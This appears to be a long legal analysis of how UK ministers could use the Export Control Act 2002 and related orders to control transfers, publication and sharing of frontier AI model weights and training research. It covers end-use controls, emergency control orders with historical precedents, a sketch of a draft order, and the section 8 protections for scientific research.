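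This would matter if ministers wanted to add model weights to a control list. The 2024 regulations show that amendments to the 2008 Order can extend to the whole UK, whereas those to Annex I extended only to England, Wales and Scotland. If ministers listed weights only in Annex I, the Belfast lab could still send them abroad unless the EU listed them too.

### Should ministers list models?

SIPRI suggests that governments publish guidance on when algorithms, data and models meet the "required" and "specially designed" tests. It also suggests new entries for specific sensitive uses of AI, such as facial recognition. But it does not think export controls can cover every transfer of widely useful models without seriously disrupting AI development and trade.

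That is a reasonable objection to a broad permanent entry. It is weaker against an entry covering only a few of the most capable models, such as those trained with more than a stated amount of computing power. The chip entries already work this way, but an engineer can calculate a chip's score from its specifications, and there is no equally good measure of how dangerous a model is. Computing power is a rough substitute, because a lab can later retrain a model to make it more capable at a small fraction of the original cost. The entry would also not cover research results unless they were listed separately.

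### When an unlisted model needs a licence

End-use controls are meant for items that are not on any control list. They depend on who will use an item and for what, because even a common laboratory pump could be used to make nerve agents. They apply to software and technology as well as goods.

The first control concerns weapons of mass destruction. The lab needs a licence for an unlisted item if officials inform it that the item is or may be intended for use in connection with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, or missiles capable of delivering them. If the lab already knows of such a use, it must tell the ECJU, which decides whether to require a licence. Under the 2008 Order, exporters who have grounds to suspect such a use also need a licence, unless they make all reasonable enquiries and satisfy themselves that nobody will use the item in this way.

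The second control concerns military use in countries under an arms embargo. According to SIPRI, the usual international version covers destinations under a United Nations embargo, but the British control is broader. In December 2021 ministers announced that they would extend it to China and allow officials to impose it when an unlisted item might be for an embargoed country's armed forces, police or security services. If the lab planned to send its weights to a Chinese company that works for the Chinese military, officials could therefore require a licence even though the model is unlisted.

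The third control is new and aims to stop people from evading sanctions by sending goods through a third country. It is in the Sanctions (EU Exit) (Miscellaneous Amendments) Regulations 2026 (SI 2026/443, according to Osborne Clarke's *Sanctions and export control* (2026)), which came into force on 13 May. Foot Anstey's *Sanctions end use controls come into effect from 13 May 2026* says the government added the control to the sanctions regimes for 11 countries, including Russia, Belarus and Iran.

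*UK Introduces Sanctions End‑Use Controls*, by the law firm Akin, describes the control as applying to certain goods and technology subject to sanctions. Brohi's *Goods exporters face stringent requirements under new compliance measures*, also from a law firm, notes that it can apply even where export controls do not otherwise cover the item. The lab's weights could therefore need a licence even if they are not on the strategic lists, but only if a sanctions regime restricted that kind of technology and officials saw a risk that somebody would divert the weights to a sanctioned country or person.

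### Could officials stop a transfer by writing to the lab?

Officials can impose an end-use control on a single exporter by notifying it. If they tell an AI lab that its model weights may be for a weapons programme, the lab needs a licence for that transfer, but a competitor sending a similar model to a different customer does not. This requires no new order or vote in Parliament, and ministers can then refuse the licence. Brohi warns businesses that the sanctions version of this control could halt exports at short notice, and Foot Anstey notes that exporting without a licence after a notification is an offence.

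This is the fastest power ministers have. Could they use it to stop the London lab from sending weights to its American parent?

The sanctions control would not apply unless officials suspected that the weights would be sent on to somewhere like Russia. The military control would not apply either, because the United States is not under an arms embargo, but it might if the parent planned to pass the weights to a military customer in an embargoed country.

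The weapons control is more promising, at least for a model that could help someone make a biological weapon. Officials only have to inform the lab that the item "may be" intended for that use, which is a low standard of proof. They could argue that the parent will make the model available to millions of people, some of whom will want to misuse it, or that the parent's security is poor enough for terrorists to steal the weights.

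The difficulty is the word "intended". A model's ability to help with a weapon does not show that anyone intends to use it for one, and the parent plans to sell subscriptions and train a successor. If capability alone were enough, officials could require a licence for almost any powerful general-purpose tool, because someone might always misuse it. A court would probably expect them to identify a more definite user or programme. Officials would have a much better case if they had intelligence that a particular employee of the parent was working for a foreign weapons programme.

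None of the three controls addresses the danger that a model could automate AI research. A developer that uses such a model to build a better one is not making a chemical weapon, supplying an embargoed army or evading sanctions. Neither is a company that moves its work abroad to avoid British rules. Ministers worried about either case would have to make a new control before they could do by letter what American officials did to Anthropic in June 2026.

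### Would a list entry stop weights going to the United States?

If ministers added frontier weights to Annex I, the lab would need a licence to send them to California, but a suitable one might already be available.

On 25 June 2026 the ECJU introduced an open general export licence for dual-use items. According to Baker McKenzie's *UK introduces new open general export licence for dual-use items*, it combines two older licences and covers exports to low-risk destinations, including the EU, the United States, Australia, Canada and Japan. Squire Patton Boggs' *The UK's new consolidated dual-use open general export licence* names South Korea, Singapore, Chile, Uruguay and the British Overseas Territories as new destinations, and notes that Singapore is not a member of the international supplier groups.

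The lab could register for this licence and send listed weights to its parent as often as it liked, provided it met the conditions. That would defeat the purpose of a control meant to keep weights in the UK.

Open general licences do not cover everything on the lists, and ministers could exclude weights, but they would have to do so in every licence that might apply. The older General Export Authorisation No 001, for example, is being phased out in Great Britain, but exporters who were registered on 1 December 2026 can continue to use it until 1 April 2027 under the notice that Mr. Sanctions reproduces. The older licence for EU destinations also remains usable until then. In Northern Ireland, the EU's version of the general authorisation continues to apply.

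The dual-use licence does not cover models on the UK Military List. If the submarine detector were on that list, the lab would need an individual licence or another open licence that covered it, even for a customer in the United States. To restrict transfers of a general-purpose model's weights, ministers would have to create a control and also withdraw the open licences that would otherwise permit those transfers.

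## How would ministers make an emergency control order?

The existing rules would let most transfers to an American parent go ahead, so ministers who wanted to keep the London lab's weights in the country would have to create a new control. The *Export Control Act 2002* gives them two ways to do so. An ordinary control order can last indefinitely, but ministers may make one only on grounds listed in a Schedule to the Act, though they can change that list. An emergency control order can cover any technology for any reason, but it must expire within 12 months.

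| | Ordinary control order | Emergency control order | Order changing the Schedule |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it can do | Impose controls on the grounds in section 5 | Impose any control that sections 1 to 4 allow | Add, remove or reword grounds, but not impose controls |
| When it can start | Before any vote | Before any vote | After both Houses approve a draft |
| Parliament's role | Either House can annul it | It lapses unless both Houses approve it within 40 days | Both Houses must approve it first |
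| How long it lasts | Until ministers revoke it | 12 months at most | Until ministers change it again |

During the Commons committee stage in 2001, an MP suspected that even those taking part in the debate were struggling to understand this arrangement (TheyWorkForYou, *Clause 3*, 2001).

The advantage of the emergency route is that ministers don't have to show that their reasons are on the list. It isn't really faster, since an ordinary order can also take effect before Parliament votes.

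### The ordinary route

The first ground in section 5, international obligations, gives ministers little help in controlling AI exports, because no treaty appears to require Britain to restrict transfers of model weights. This ground once included EU law generally, but now includes only the EU rules that still apply because of the Northern Ireland arrangements.

Otherwise, the technology has to fall into a category in the Schedule. One category is military technology, which ministers can control without pointing to any harm it might do. The submarine detector would qualify because the lab adapted it for military use, but the general-purpose model probably would not. For that model, ministers would need the category based on harm. It covers technology whose transfer or use is capable of having a "relevant consequence", and the Schedule to the *Export Control Act 2002* sets out five groups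 of these:

- **A:** harm to the national security of the UK, its dependencies or a friendly state, or to the security of their armed forces.
- **B:** harm to peace, security or stability in any region of the world, or within any country other than the UK.
- **C:** acts anywhere that help people to develop, produce or use weapons of mass destruction.
- **D:** threats to international peace, breaches of the law of armed conflict, internal repression and breaches of human rights, or acts that facilitate them.
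- **E:** terrorism or serious crime anywhere, or acts that facilitate it.

An ordinary order stands once ministers make it, unless either House votes to annul it, usually within 40 days, according to TheyWorkForYou's *Clause 12* (2001). Parliament very rarely does so. Ministers normally wait a few weeks before bringing an order into force. For example, they made *The Export Control (Amendment) Regulations 2025* (2025) on 28 April, laid them before Parliament the next day and brought them into force on 20 May. This three-week gap is a convention that the Act does not require, and ministers can shorten it if they explain why.

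### Do frontier weights already fit the Schedule?

There is a good case that the London lab's model weights fall within the Schedule, which requires only that the transfer or use of the technology be "capable of" a listed consequence, "direct or indirect". If government testers had found that a model could break into hospital computer systems, anyone who obtained its weights could use them for serious crime, which is in group E. A model that gave real help with a biological weapon would come under group C. Officials could not easily use the existing weapons end-use control on the lab because that control depends on what someone intends.

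Under paragraph 3(3) of the Schedule, the Secretary of State also determines, when making the order, whether technology of a particular description could have such a consequence. A court could overturn a decision that no reasonable minister would have reached, but it would be reluctant to substitute its own view of what a model can do.

The argument against is that almost anything can help a criminal, including a van or a chemistry textbook. If that were enough to justify an order, section 5 would restrict nothing, and the legislation Parliament passed after the Scott inquiry would have left ministers with the same power as before. A court might therefore look for a real connection between the technology and the harm. An order covering every model above a certain size would be open to challenge because some of those models might be harmless.

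Research results are harder to cover. A cheaper training method causes harm only if someone trains a model with it, the model turns out to be dangerous, and someone misuses it. Ministers could rely on the word "indirect" to cover this chain of events, but the lab could dispute every step.

The automation of AI research is not on the list either. Ministers would probably rely on group A and argue that a hostile state with the weights could improve its own models quickly enough to threaten British security. That argument is plausible but partly a forecast. Other motives, such as keeping a valuable company in Britain, would not fit the list. Simply wanting time to check whether a warning was true would not fit either, although ministers could reply that the technology need only be capable of harm.

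The ordinary route would probably work for the weights of a model with well-documented dangerous abilities. It seems much less likely to work for general training methods, or for a new model that nobody outside the lab has tested.

Ministers could remove the doubt by adding AI models to the Schedule under section 12. But they would have to lay a draft before Parliament, win a vote in both Houses, and then make a separate control order. That would be sensible before or after an emergency, but during one the lab could transfer its weights before both Houses had voted.

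### What the emergency route changes

Section 6(1) exempts an emergency order from section 5. The Department for Business, Innovation and Skills' *Explanatory Memorandum to the Export Control (Amendment) (No. 2) Order 2011* (2011) describes this as a power to impose controls "for any purpose". The minister could therefore act on an untested warning, or because of a danger that nobody foresaw in 2002.

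The order can only do what sections 1 to 4 allow, so it could not stop the American parent from using the copy it already has. The Act's separate protection for scientific communication and publication still applies, and so does human rights law. A court could also strike down an irrational order.

An order made under this wider power can bind people as soon as a minister signs it, but under section 13(2) it lapses after 40 days unless both the Commons and the Lords have approved it. An ordinary order, by contrast, stays in force if Parliament does nothing. Either House can block an emergency order but neither can amend it, so members who liked the control on weights but disliked the one on research would have to accept or reject both.

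Under the wording of section 13(2), the order would stay in force until the fortieth day even if the Lords rejected it on the tenth. Ministers would come under great pressure to revoke it, but they could use the time to seek a second vote.

### The deadlines for an order made on 7 December 2026

If the business secretary signed an emergency order on Monday 7 December 2026, it would have to expire by the end of 6 December 2027, because the 12 months include the day of signing. Bringing the order into force a week after signing would not change that deadline.

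The 40 days also include the day of signing. Twenty-five of them fall in December, so without a Christmas recess the last would be 15 January 2027. But section 13(3) excludes any time when Parliament is dissolved for an election or prorogued between sessions, or when either House is adjourned for more than four days. A Christmas recess would therefore make the period end later, though ordinary weekends still count towards the 40 days.

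For example, if both Houses finished on Thursday 17 December and returned on Monday 4 January, the 17 days in between would not count. Eleven days would have passed before the break, leaving 29 afterwards, so the deadline would move to 1 February. If the Lords did not return until Wednesday 6 January, the deadline would move to 3 February, because the count pauses while either House is away.

Ministers would have much longer if the emergency came during the summer recess. An order signed on the first day of a six-week recess could bind the lab for 82 days before Parliament had to vote on it. The 12-month limit runs continuously, including during recess.

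### Execution drugs and Libyan banknotes

Ministers made at least four emergency orders between November 2010 and April 2011. None of them concerned military equipment or computers.

The first dealt with sodium thiopental, an anaesthetic that some American states used in executions. The drug was scarce in the United States, and at least one state had looked for supplies abroad. On 28 October 2010, lawyers for a prisoner facing execution asked the Secretary of State to control exports of the drug from Britain. He refused, mainly because a control might delay medicine for patients, and refused again on 12 November.

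While the dispute was in court, officials consulted American lawyers, who agreed that US federal law did not then allow anyone to import the drug for medical use, so a British control would not harm American patients. The Department for Business, Innovation and Skills' *Explanatory Memorandum to the Export Control (Amendment) (No. 3) Order 2010* (2010) records that the Secretary of State changed his mind on Sunday 28 November. The decision had taken a month, but a minister signed the order the next day. The Lords considered it three weeks later, as Hansard's *Monday 20th December 2010* (2010) shows.

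On Friday 25 February 2011, while Colonel Gaddafi's government was violently suppressing an uprising in Libya, British ministers learned that a commercial printer in the UK held Libyan banknotes worth nearly £900 million. The Libyan central bank wanted all of them urgently, and the printer had no contractual grounds to delay delivery. Ministers feared that members of the regime would steal the money or use it to pay for more repression.

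In Hansard's *Tuesday 29th March 2011* (2011), the minister, Lord Green, told the Lords that the government had considered other options before making the order. It was already seeking a United Nations asset freeze but did not know when one would come or whether it would cover the central bank. It also considered the Proceeds of Crime Act, but chose export control as the "quickest and most robust" method. Officials drafted the order over the weekend.

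*The Export Control (Amendment) Order 2011* took effect on Sunday 27 February, two days after ministers heard about the banknotes. Ministers normally have to lay this kind of order in Parliament before it takes effect, but Parliament was not sitting. The Statutory Instruments Act 1946 allows an exception in urgent cases, so the department wrote to the Speakers of both Houses to explain, and laid the order on the Monday.

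Ministers then found out about a second contract, for Libyan coins. On 2 March they replaced the order with *The Export Control (Amendment) (No. 2) Order 2011* (2011), which covered both. They signed it, laid it and brought it into force that day, at 7 p.m. The new version also corrected minor drafting faults and changed "uncirculated" banknotes to "unissued" ones. The first order had been drafted over a weekend and needed correcting within three days. An order on neural networks drafted that quickly would probably need correcting too.

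Money laundering is presumably a serious crime, so ministers might have been able to fit the banknotes into the Schedule. By using section 6, they avoided having to settle that question over a weekend. Ministers could also use section 6 for AI model weights, even if they thought the weights probably met the ordinary test.

The banknote printer asked the government for help because it wanted a legal reason not to deliver. It was willing to wait, and the notes had to go by air or sea. The London lab might also ask for help if its staff were worried about what the parent would do with a model, but if it wanted to send the weights, two days would be plenty of time. Ministers would therefore need to have a draft order ready before the warning came, and to keep quiet about it. The Act does not require them to consult anyone before making an order. Officials spoke to the main trade associations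 before the thiopental order, but a similar conversation about weights could prompt the transfer that ministers wanted to stop.

The fourth order, made in April 2011, replaced the first and added three more drugs that American states might use in executions. All four orders controlled goods under section 1, so they are not a template for controlling intangible transfers.

### What an order can contain

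As well as prohibiting transfers, an order under section 7 can specify who grants licences (not necessarily the business secretary), create exceptions, and require people to keep records and give information to anyone named in the order. Ministers could therefore require the London lab to tell the AI Security Institute how many copies of the weights exist and who can open them. If the emergency began with an uncertain warning, that information might be as useful as the ban. The order can also specify how officials may use the information and whom they may share it with.

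It can also create criminal offences, with a maximum sentence of ten years. The maximum was seven years when Parliament passed the Act, according to its explanatory notes.

Under section 7(2), an order can bind the Crown, meaning the government itself. This could matter if the AI Security Institute held a copy of the weights for testing and wanted to share it with a foreign counterpart. An order can also amend or repeal provisions of "any Act or subordinate legislation". Ministers could use this power only for, or in connection with, the controls that the Export Control Act allows, so they could not use an export order to write a general AI law.

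### A sketch of an order on frontier weights

The past emergency orders were very short. The main provision of the Libyan order was one sentence, which ministers inserted into *The Export Control Order 2008*, where it stayed until it expired on 1 March 2012. An order on weights would have to be longer, because a file can leave the country in more ways than a crate of banknotes. In plain language, its main articles might be:

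1. This Order starts at 6 p.m. on 7 December 2026 and expires at the end of 6 December 2027.
2. Nobody may send covered weights out of the United Kingdom by any means, or let a person abroad open or copy them, without a licence under this Order.
3. A United Kingdom person may not send covered weights from one foreign place to another, or allow a transfer that is within their control, without a licence under this Order.
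4. "Covered weights" means the weights of any model named in the Annex, of any model that someone has made by retraining a named model, and of any model that someone trained with more than [X] operations. It does not include weights that the public could lawfully download before 7 December 2026.
5. Nobody may send unpublished information about how to train a covered model to a person abroad without a licence under this Order, if they know or suspect that the recipient will use it for that purpose.
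6. Articles 2 and 3 do not prevent a company from answering customers' queries, if the customers cannot obtain the weights.
7. Anyone in the United Kingdom who holds covered weights must tell the AI Security Institute within 48 hours where each copy is and who can open it, and must keep a record of every transfer.
8. Anyone who knowingly breaks article 2, 3 or 5 commits an offence and may go to prison for up to ten years.

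Article 2 needs the powers in both section 1 and section 2, because the lab could post the weights on a hard drive instead of sending them electronically. Without the phrase "under this Order", the lab might argue that an open general export licence it already held for exports to the United States also covered the weights.

Article 5 is the most open to challenge because it restricts what researchers may tell each other. Ministers might prefer to put it in a separate order, so that the control on weights would remain in force if Parliament or a court rejected the control on research.

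Ministers worried about automated AI research might leave out Article 6. But including it would let the lab keep serving foreign customers while ministers investigated, which would make the order much easier to defend in both Houses.

### Training compute, capability or use?

The hardest part to draft is the definition in article 4. The simplest approach is to name the model, as the Libyan orders covered specific banknotes and coins. The order would be clear, and officials could write it in an hour. But it would not cover a similar model at another lab that ministers had not heard of. The named model's developer could also retrain it slightly and rename it, which is why the sketch covers retrained versions.

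A threshold based on training compute, the total number of calculations in a training run, would cover models that ministers did not know about. A lab has records of how much computing power it used, so it could tell in advance whether it needed a licence. The drafters would have to decide which calculations count towards the threshold, because a lab may use one model to produce training data for another, and an order that counted only the second model's training would miss much of the computation. The threshold might also exclude a small but dangerous model that learned from a large one's answers, or include a huge weather-forecasting model that poses no threat.

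Defining weights by capability comes closest to what ministers care about. An order might cover any model that can complete AI research tasks that would take a skilled person a week. But a model's test score depends on which tasks the testers choose, what tools they give it and how hard they try to get the best out of it, so two competent teams could disagree about whether the same model was covered. That would be a problem in any regulation, and it is much worse when people can be imprisoned for a breach. A lab might also avoid running a test if a high score meant that it needed a licence.

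Ministers could deal with this by applying the control only to models on a published list, based on the AI Security Institute's tests. Section 7(2)(c) lets an order refer to a document as revised "from time to time", so officials might be able to add a model without a new order. The Act gives the example of technical lists underlying international obligations. A list that the government wrote and extended by itself would be more controversial, because each addition would widen a criminal offence without a vote in Parliament. Making a new order for each important addition would be safer.

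The last option is to define technology by its use, which section 2(3) expressly allows. This suits research results, because nobody can measure a training method in calculations or test its capabilities in the usual way. Article 5 of the sketch takes this approach. A definition by use works badly for weights, because section 2(3) refers to the uses to which technology "may be put", and a strong general-purpose model may be put to nearly any use. An order covering all software that people could use in AI research would include ordinary programming tools.

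The execution-drug orders show how to narrow this kind of rule. *The Export Control (Amendment) (No. 3) Order 2011* (2011) covered only products suitable for injection, and only if they were going to the United States or the exporter knew that they would end up there, so a hospital in Canada could still buy them. An order on training methods could likewise depend on who the recipient is and what the sender knows.

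A first order would probably work best if it named the model and its retrained versions, and included a compute threshold to catch similar models elsewhere. A capability test would be more useful later, when officials were deciding which transfers to license.

### Could a second order follow the first?

The Act does not expressly limit ministers to one emergency order on the same subject. If the first order ran until the end of 6 December 2027, they could sign another that day and keep the control in place until the end of 5 December 2028. Both Houses would have to approve the new order within its own 40-day period.

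Ministers have already done something close to this. The first thiopental order was due to expire on 28 November 2011, but the order of April 2011 replaced it early and imposed the same control until 13 April 2012. Ministers therefore restricted exports of the drug to the United States for more than 16 months under a power whose orders expire after 12. Hansard's *Tuesday 7th June 2011* (2011) records that the Lords considered the second order on 7 June, more than seven weeks after ministers had made it. This was possible only because recesses did not count towards the 40-day limit.

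The department had promised in its memoranda on both the thiopental order and the second Libyan order to consider, during the 12 months, whether a further order was needed.

Under section 6(2), ministers can amend or re-enact an earlier control order without meeting the test in section 5 again, as long as they do not add or strengthen controls. Under section 6(3), emergency orders do not count as earlier orders for this purpose. Otherwise, ministers could make an emergency order for any reason and then re-enact it permanently. A permanent control on weights would therefore have to satisfy section 5, however long the temporary one had lasted.

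A lab could argue that this also rules out repeated emergency orders. Parliament sought to stop a temporary control from becoming permanent without proper grounds, and a new order every December would in effect make it permanent. Courts can strike down the use of a power that defeats the purpose of the Act that created it. Against this, section 6(3) blocks only the shortcut in section 6(2) and does not stop ministers from using section 6(1) again. Parliament would also have to approve every renewal, which it does not have to do for an ordinary order.

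The second argument seems stronger for one renewal, particularly if the danger was still developing, but it would weaken each year. By the fourth or fifth order, a court might well ask why ministers had neither shown that the weights met section 5 nor asked Parliament to change the Schedule.

In March 2012 ministers switched to the ordinary route for the execution drugs, using sections 1 and 5 to make *The Export Control (Amendment) Order 2012* (2012). It kept the control on one of the four drugs, pancuronium bromide, with no expiry date. The order did not specify which category of the Schedule the drug came under, although breaches of human rights seem the most likely. If a muscle relaxant used in hospitals can satisfy section 5 because an American prison might use it in executions, the weights of a model that can plan cyberattacks should satisfy it fairly easily.

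The changeover also left a weekend without controls, because the emergency order expired on Friday 13 April 2012 and the permanent one started on Monday 16 April. The gap probably made no difference to the trade in pancuronium bromide, but a lab could send its weights to several countries in that time. Ministers replacing an emergency order on AI would need to start the new control before the old one ended.

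## Could an order stop research results from being shared or published?

Ministers could restrict the sharing of research, and even its publication, but only as far as is necessary. This limit comes from section 8 of the *Export Control Act 2002*, and it matters most for a rule like article 5 of the sketch, which would stop people from sending unpublished training methods to anyone abroad who would use them. Under section 8, ministers may not make a control order that has the effect of "prohibiting or regulating" any of these activities:

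- communicating information "in the ordinary course of scientific research"
- making information generally available to the public
- communicating information that is already generally available to the public

The exception is where the interference is "necessary (and no more than is necessary)".

Because the section covers "regulating", ministers cannot avoid the test by requiring a licence instead of imposing a ban. The test also depends on an order's effect, not on what ministers intended. An order aimed at frontier weights could fail the test if it also stopped university researchers from sending each other small experimental models, even if nobody in government had thought about those models.

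Emergency orders must pass this test too, because section 6(1) lifts only the limits in section 5. Section 5 begins with the words "Subject to section 6", as the High Court set out in *The King (on the application of Al-Haq)* (Males and Steyn, 2025), a judgment on arms exports. Section 8 has no such opening and applies to every control order. Even in an emergency, a minister therefore needs a serious reason to restrict research. Fear that a hostile state would use a training method to build cyberweapons might be enough, but a wish to keep a valuable company in Britain almost certainly would not be. Wanting time to check a warning might justify a pause of a few weeks on sharing one method, but probably not a year's ban covering a whole field.

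Under section 8(2), the Secretary of State decides whether the interference is necessary in the circumstances when the order is made, and must consider both the reasons for the control and the need to respect the freedom it restricts. If an American lab published the same method three months later, the order would probably remain valid. But to make a second emergency order the next year, ministers would have to decide again whether the interference was necessary, and by then the method might be common knowledge.

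Section 8 limits only the making of orders. Once a valid order requires a licence for certain research, section 8 does not directly govern an official's decision to refuse a licence or to inform a single exporter by letter that an end-use control applies. Anyone challenging those decisions would have to rely mainly on general public law and human rights law.

### How Parliament came to protect research

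The Bill that became the Act did not protect research at first. Early in 2002, Times Higher Education reported that academics might have to ask the government's permission before publishing work or appointing foreign research students. According to The Independent, the original Bill would have let the government review and suppress scientific papers. Ministers denied any such plans, but Universities UK, which represents vice-chancellors, worried about how a later government might use the powers.

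UK Parliament's *Export Control Bill* (2002) records that the Lords defeated the government by 150 votes to 108 on 18 April. They voted for a clause from the Conservative peer Baroness Miller that would have exempted public information, publishing, and any transfer "in the ordinary course of academic teaching or research", according to the text in Hansard's *HL Deb 23 July 2002 vol 638 cc214-6* (2002). The teaching and research exemption did not cover weapons of mass destruction or, after a later amendment, military technology.

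The government's own, weaker clause required ministers to "have regard" to the need to avoid unreasonable restrictions on publishing. Baroness Miller called this "only the lowest kind of whisper of a restriction" in the May debate, recorded in Hansard's *Export Control Bill*.

The Commons rejected the Miller clause on 24 June 2002. The minister, Nigel Griffiths, objected that it would let an academic send research overseas on how to make electric shock batons, although the government had banned such exports because of evidence of torture (Hansard, *HC Deb 24 June 2002 vol 387 cc662-77*). Robert Key, for the Conservatives, replied that the government's alternative left the decision to ministers, and that courts "almost never interfere" when a minister invokes national security. He also pointed out that the alternative did not protect the private stage of research, when scientists exchange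 rough drafts and false starts they may never publish.

The two sides reached a compromise in July 2002, after negotiations that Baroness Miller described in Hansard (*HL Deb 23 July 2002 vol 638 cc206-14*). The department's first draft allowed interference whenever the Secretary of State "is satisfied that it is necessary". She refused it because it made the minister's opinion decisive. She rejected four more drafts in about six hours before they agreed on the present wording. The Lords accepted it on 23 July and the Commons the next day.

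The final clause added communication in the ordinary course of research to the protected activities and replaced the duty to "have regard" with a test of necessity. The people who had negotiated it gave different accounts of that test. Baroness Miller said that a minister's decision would be open to "judicial review on the merits", which suggests that a court could decide for itself whether a restriction was necessary. The science minister, Lord Sainsbury, had just described a narrower review to the House, in which a court could check whether the minister had looked at the relevant facts, identified the interference and weighed it against the reasons for control, and whether a reasonable person could reach the same conclusion.

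The wording gives each account some support. Section 8(1) treats necessity as a factual condition of the order, while section 8(2) leaves the Secretary of State to determine it. Lord Sainsbury's account probably fits better, because Parliament had little reason to name the Secretary of State as the judge of necessity if a court would decide the question afresh.

### What the current rules exempt

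An order can formally comply with section 8 in a single sentence. In the preamble to *The Export Control Order 2008*, the Secretary of State declares that, having considered the reasons for the controls and the need to respect the protected freedoms, he "has determined that such regulation is necessary". The preamble does not explain why. The 2003 order reproduced by vLex has an even shorter statement, recording only that ministers acted "having regard to the matters specified in section 8". An emergency order could use the same wording, but if the London lab went to court, ministers would need records showing that someone had weighed the reasons for the controls against the protected freedoms.

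In practice, article 18 of *The Export Control Order 2008* protects research by exempting technology in the public domain, the minimum needed for a patent application, and transfers "in the course of basic scientific research". Similar exemptions apply to the dual-use list. Basic research means work done "principally to acquire new knowledge" of fundamental principles or observable facts, and not primarily directed towards a specific practical aim.

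A lot of AI research would not meet that definition. A study of why neural networks can handle examples they were not trained on is probably basic, but a method for halving the cost of training has an obvious practical aim. The government's guidance, *Export controls applying to academic research*, suggests using technology readiness levels, a scale that runs from 1 (basic principles) to 9 (a proven working system). Research at levels 1 to 3 is more likely to qualify, and so is work whose only intended output is a journal article. The guidance says that basic research must be done "solely" for new knowledge, which is stricter than the Order's "principally". The exemption does not apply if there are concerns about the end use or the recipient.

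Companies have even less reason to rely on the exemption. Imperial College London's *Decontrols & Exemptions from Export Controls* warns staff that it usually does not cover applied research or collaborations with commercial partners.

The public domain exemption covers technology that is "available without restriction upon further dissemination", apart from copyright restrictions. Imperial College London tells its researchers that material does not qualify if people have to register for it or if only certain people can see it. Under government guidance, research is not in the public domain until it is published. Someone who sends controlled research overseas for peer review therefore needs a licence, but this requirement ends once the paper is published.

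That is hard to reconcile with what ministers told Parliament. In the May debate (Hansard), Lord Sainsbury assured peers there would be "no problem" if the aim was to put the research into the public domain. He was defending the government's earlier clause, and the final one was supposed to protect researchers better.

The exemption can also favour wide publication over limited sharing. Key said that, on the government's account, an inventor who found a way to jam satellite navigation could post the design on a web page where the Taliban could download it, but would need a licence to present it at a closed NATO conference. Griffiths confirmed that encryption software on an open website would be in the public domain. But Imperial warns that publishing controlled technology to get around the controls might be a crime. The exemption clearly covers what is already public, but whether it covers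 the act of publishing is less clear.

### A paper for a journal and a method for a colleague

Suppose an emergency order containing article 5 is in force, and a researcher at the London lab wants to publish a cheaper way to train large models. Submitting the paper to a journal would probably be allowed. Article 5 applies only if the sender knows or suspects that the recipient will use the information to train a covered model, and most reviewers only read the paper. But article 5 as drafted could stop the paper from being published, because the researcher would expect rival labs abroad to try the method.

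Ministers would need good reasons to ban publication. They would have to consider whether a milder measure would work, such as leaving out a few crucial settings, delaying publication for a month, or giving the AI Security Institute two weeks to object. If one of these would deal with the danger, a ban would be more than necessary. But a court might accept that ministers with a credible warning could not wait for proof, because nobody can withdraw a method once it is published.

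Suppose the researcher wants to send the unpublished method to a co-author at an American university. Academics worried about a similar situation in 2002. In the June debate in Hansard, Key described a researcher who had worked with scientists in Norway and Israel on encryption software for a US government competition. Officials told him that such an exchange would need a licence once the new controls were in place, and Key said the research would then not get done.

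Ministers would also have to explain why it was dangerous to send the method to a colleague in an allied country. Their best answer would be that they could not control where the method went next. An exemption for university collaborations would make the order easier to defend but would leave a gap, because some AI academics also work for companies.

### Is secret commercial research protected?

The London lab does not publish most of its valuable results in journals. Suppose it writes an internal memo that compares twenty training approaches, explains why most of them failed, and recommends settings for the next model. The lab marks the memo secret and sends it to its parent company's engineers in California. Is that communication "in the ordinary course of scientific research"?

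The lab could argue from the wording of section 8, which refers to "scientific research" and does not mention universities or publication. Parliament had considered the phrase "academic teaching or research" in the Miller clause and chose a different one. Griffiths told the Commons that the final clause applied to "all those engaged in scientific research" (Hansard's *HC Deb 24 July 2002 vol 389 cc1045-50* (2002)). Baroness Sharp, a Liberal Democrat who had campaigned for it, welcomed the recognition that a great deal of research is never made public. The lab's staff form hypotheses, run experiments and share the results with their colleagues, as other scientists do.

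Ministers could reply that the debate was about academics. When Lord Sainsbury introduced the final clause, he said it dealt with conversations between academics and their students, and with work that researchers keep private until they publish it. In May he had said the government would "have to draw the line" at applied research that was not leading to a paper. Without such a line, an arms manufacturer's secret work on missiles would count as protected research, a strange result in an Act about arms exports. Ministers could also say that choosing settings for a commercial product is engineering rather than research.

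Section 8 does not exempt anything outright, so the missile example is less of a problem than it seems. Ministers can still control missile research if that is necessary, and it plainly is. A court could therefore read "scientific research" broadly and consider commercial secrecy when deciding whether an order is necessary. An order interferes less with open scientific exchange when the employer already forbids staff to show the memo to outsiders.

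On that reading, section 8 would probably protect the memo's experimental findings but not its recommended settings. Since both are in the same document, ministers would be wise to assume that section 8 applied to all of it. However, if the lab heard that an order was coming and sent its entire research archive to California overnight, it would struggle to show that it did so in the "ordinary course" of research.

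### Releasing model weights to the public

The London lab might also put its weights on a public website for anyone to download. If the model is general-purpose, the lab probably needs no licence to do this today. Article 2 of the sketch would forbid publishing them this way, because people abroad could then copy the weights.

Section 8 would apply to that ban. Ministers can control electronic transfers of weights under section 2 only if the weights are information, and section 8 protects making information generally available, so the government could hardly argue otherwise. This protection is not limited to science, so it would apply even if the lab's motive was to win customers from a competitor.

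Lord Sainsbury told the Lords in May that "generally available to the public" describes things a member of the public could find with reasonable diligence and lawfully obtain. That is looser than the 2008 Order's definition of the public domain. If a lab made people register before downloading model weights, or banned them from passing copies on, the weights would probably not be in the public domain under the Order, but they could still be generally available under the Act. Selling access to a model on the lab's servers would not make the weights generally available, because customers never get them.

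Ministers would have a stronger case for stopping the release of dangerous weights than for stopping a paper, because weights are ready to run, while readers of a paper would still have to do a lot of work and pay for a lot of computing power. Licence conditions cannot limit who receives weights that anyone can download. If government tests showed that a model gave real help with biological weapons, a ban on releasing its weights might be the only effective measure, and the lab could still publish its scientific findings and sell access to the model.

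Ministers' case for a ban would be much weaker if equally capable weights were already available from a developer in another country, since the ban would then achieve very little. Ministers would also have to consider the loss to outside researchers, including those who study safety, who can examine a model far more closely when they have its weights. In the United States the same dispute would raise constitutional questions about free speech, but under the British Act it is mostly about whether the ban is necessary.

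Once the weights are public, stopping people from passing them on would be very hard to justify. Lord Moser asked in the July debate what could justify a ban on communicating public information. According to Hansard, Lord Sainsbury found it "difficult to envisage", but suggested that information might be generally known and still out of reach for a particular country or company that would misuse it. Weights on an open website are unlikely to be out of reach in this way.

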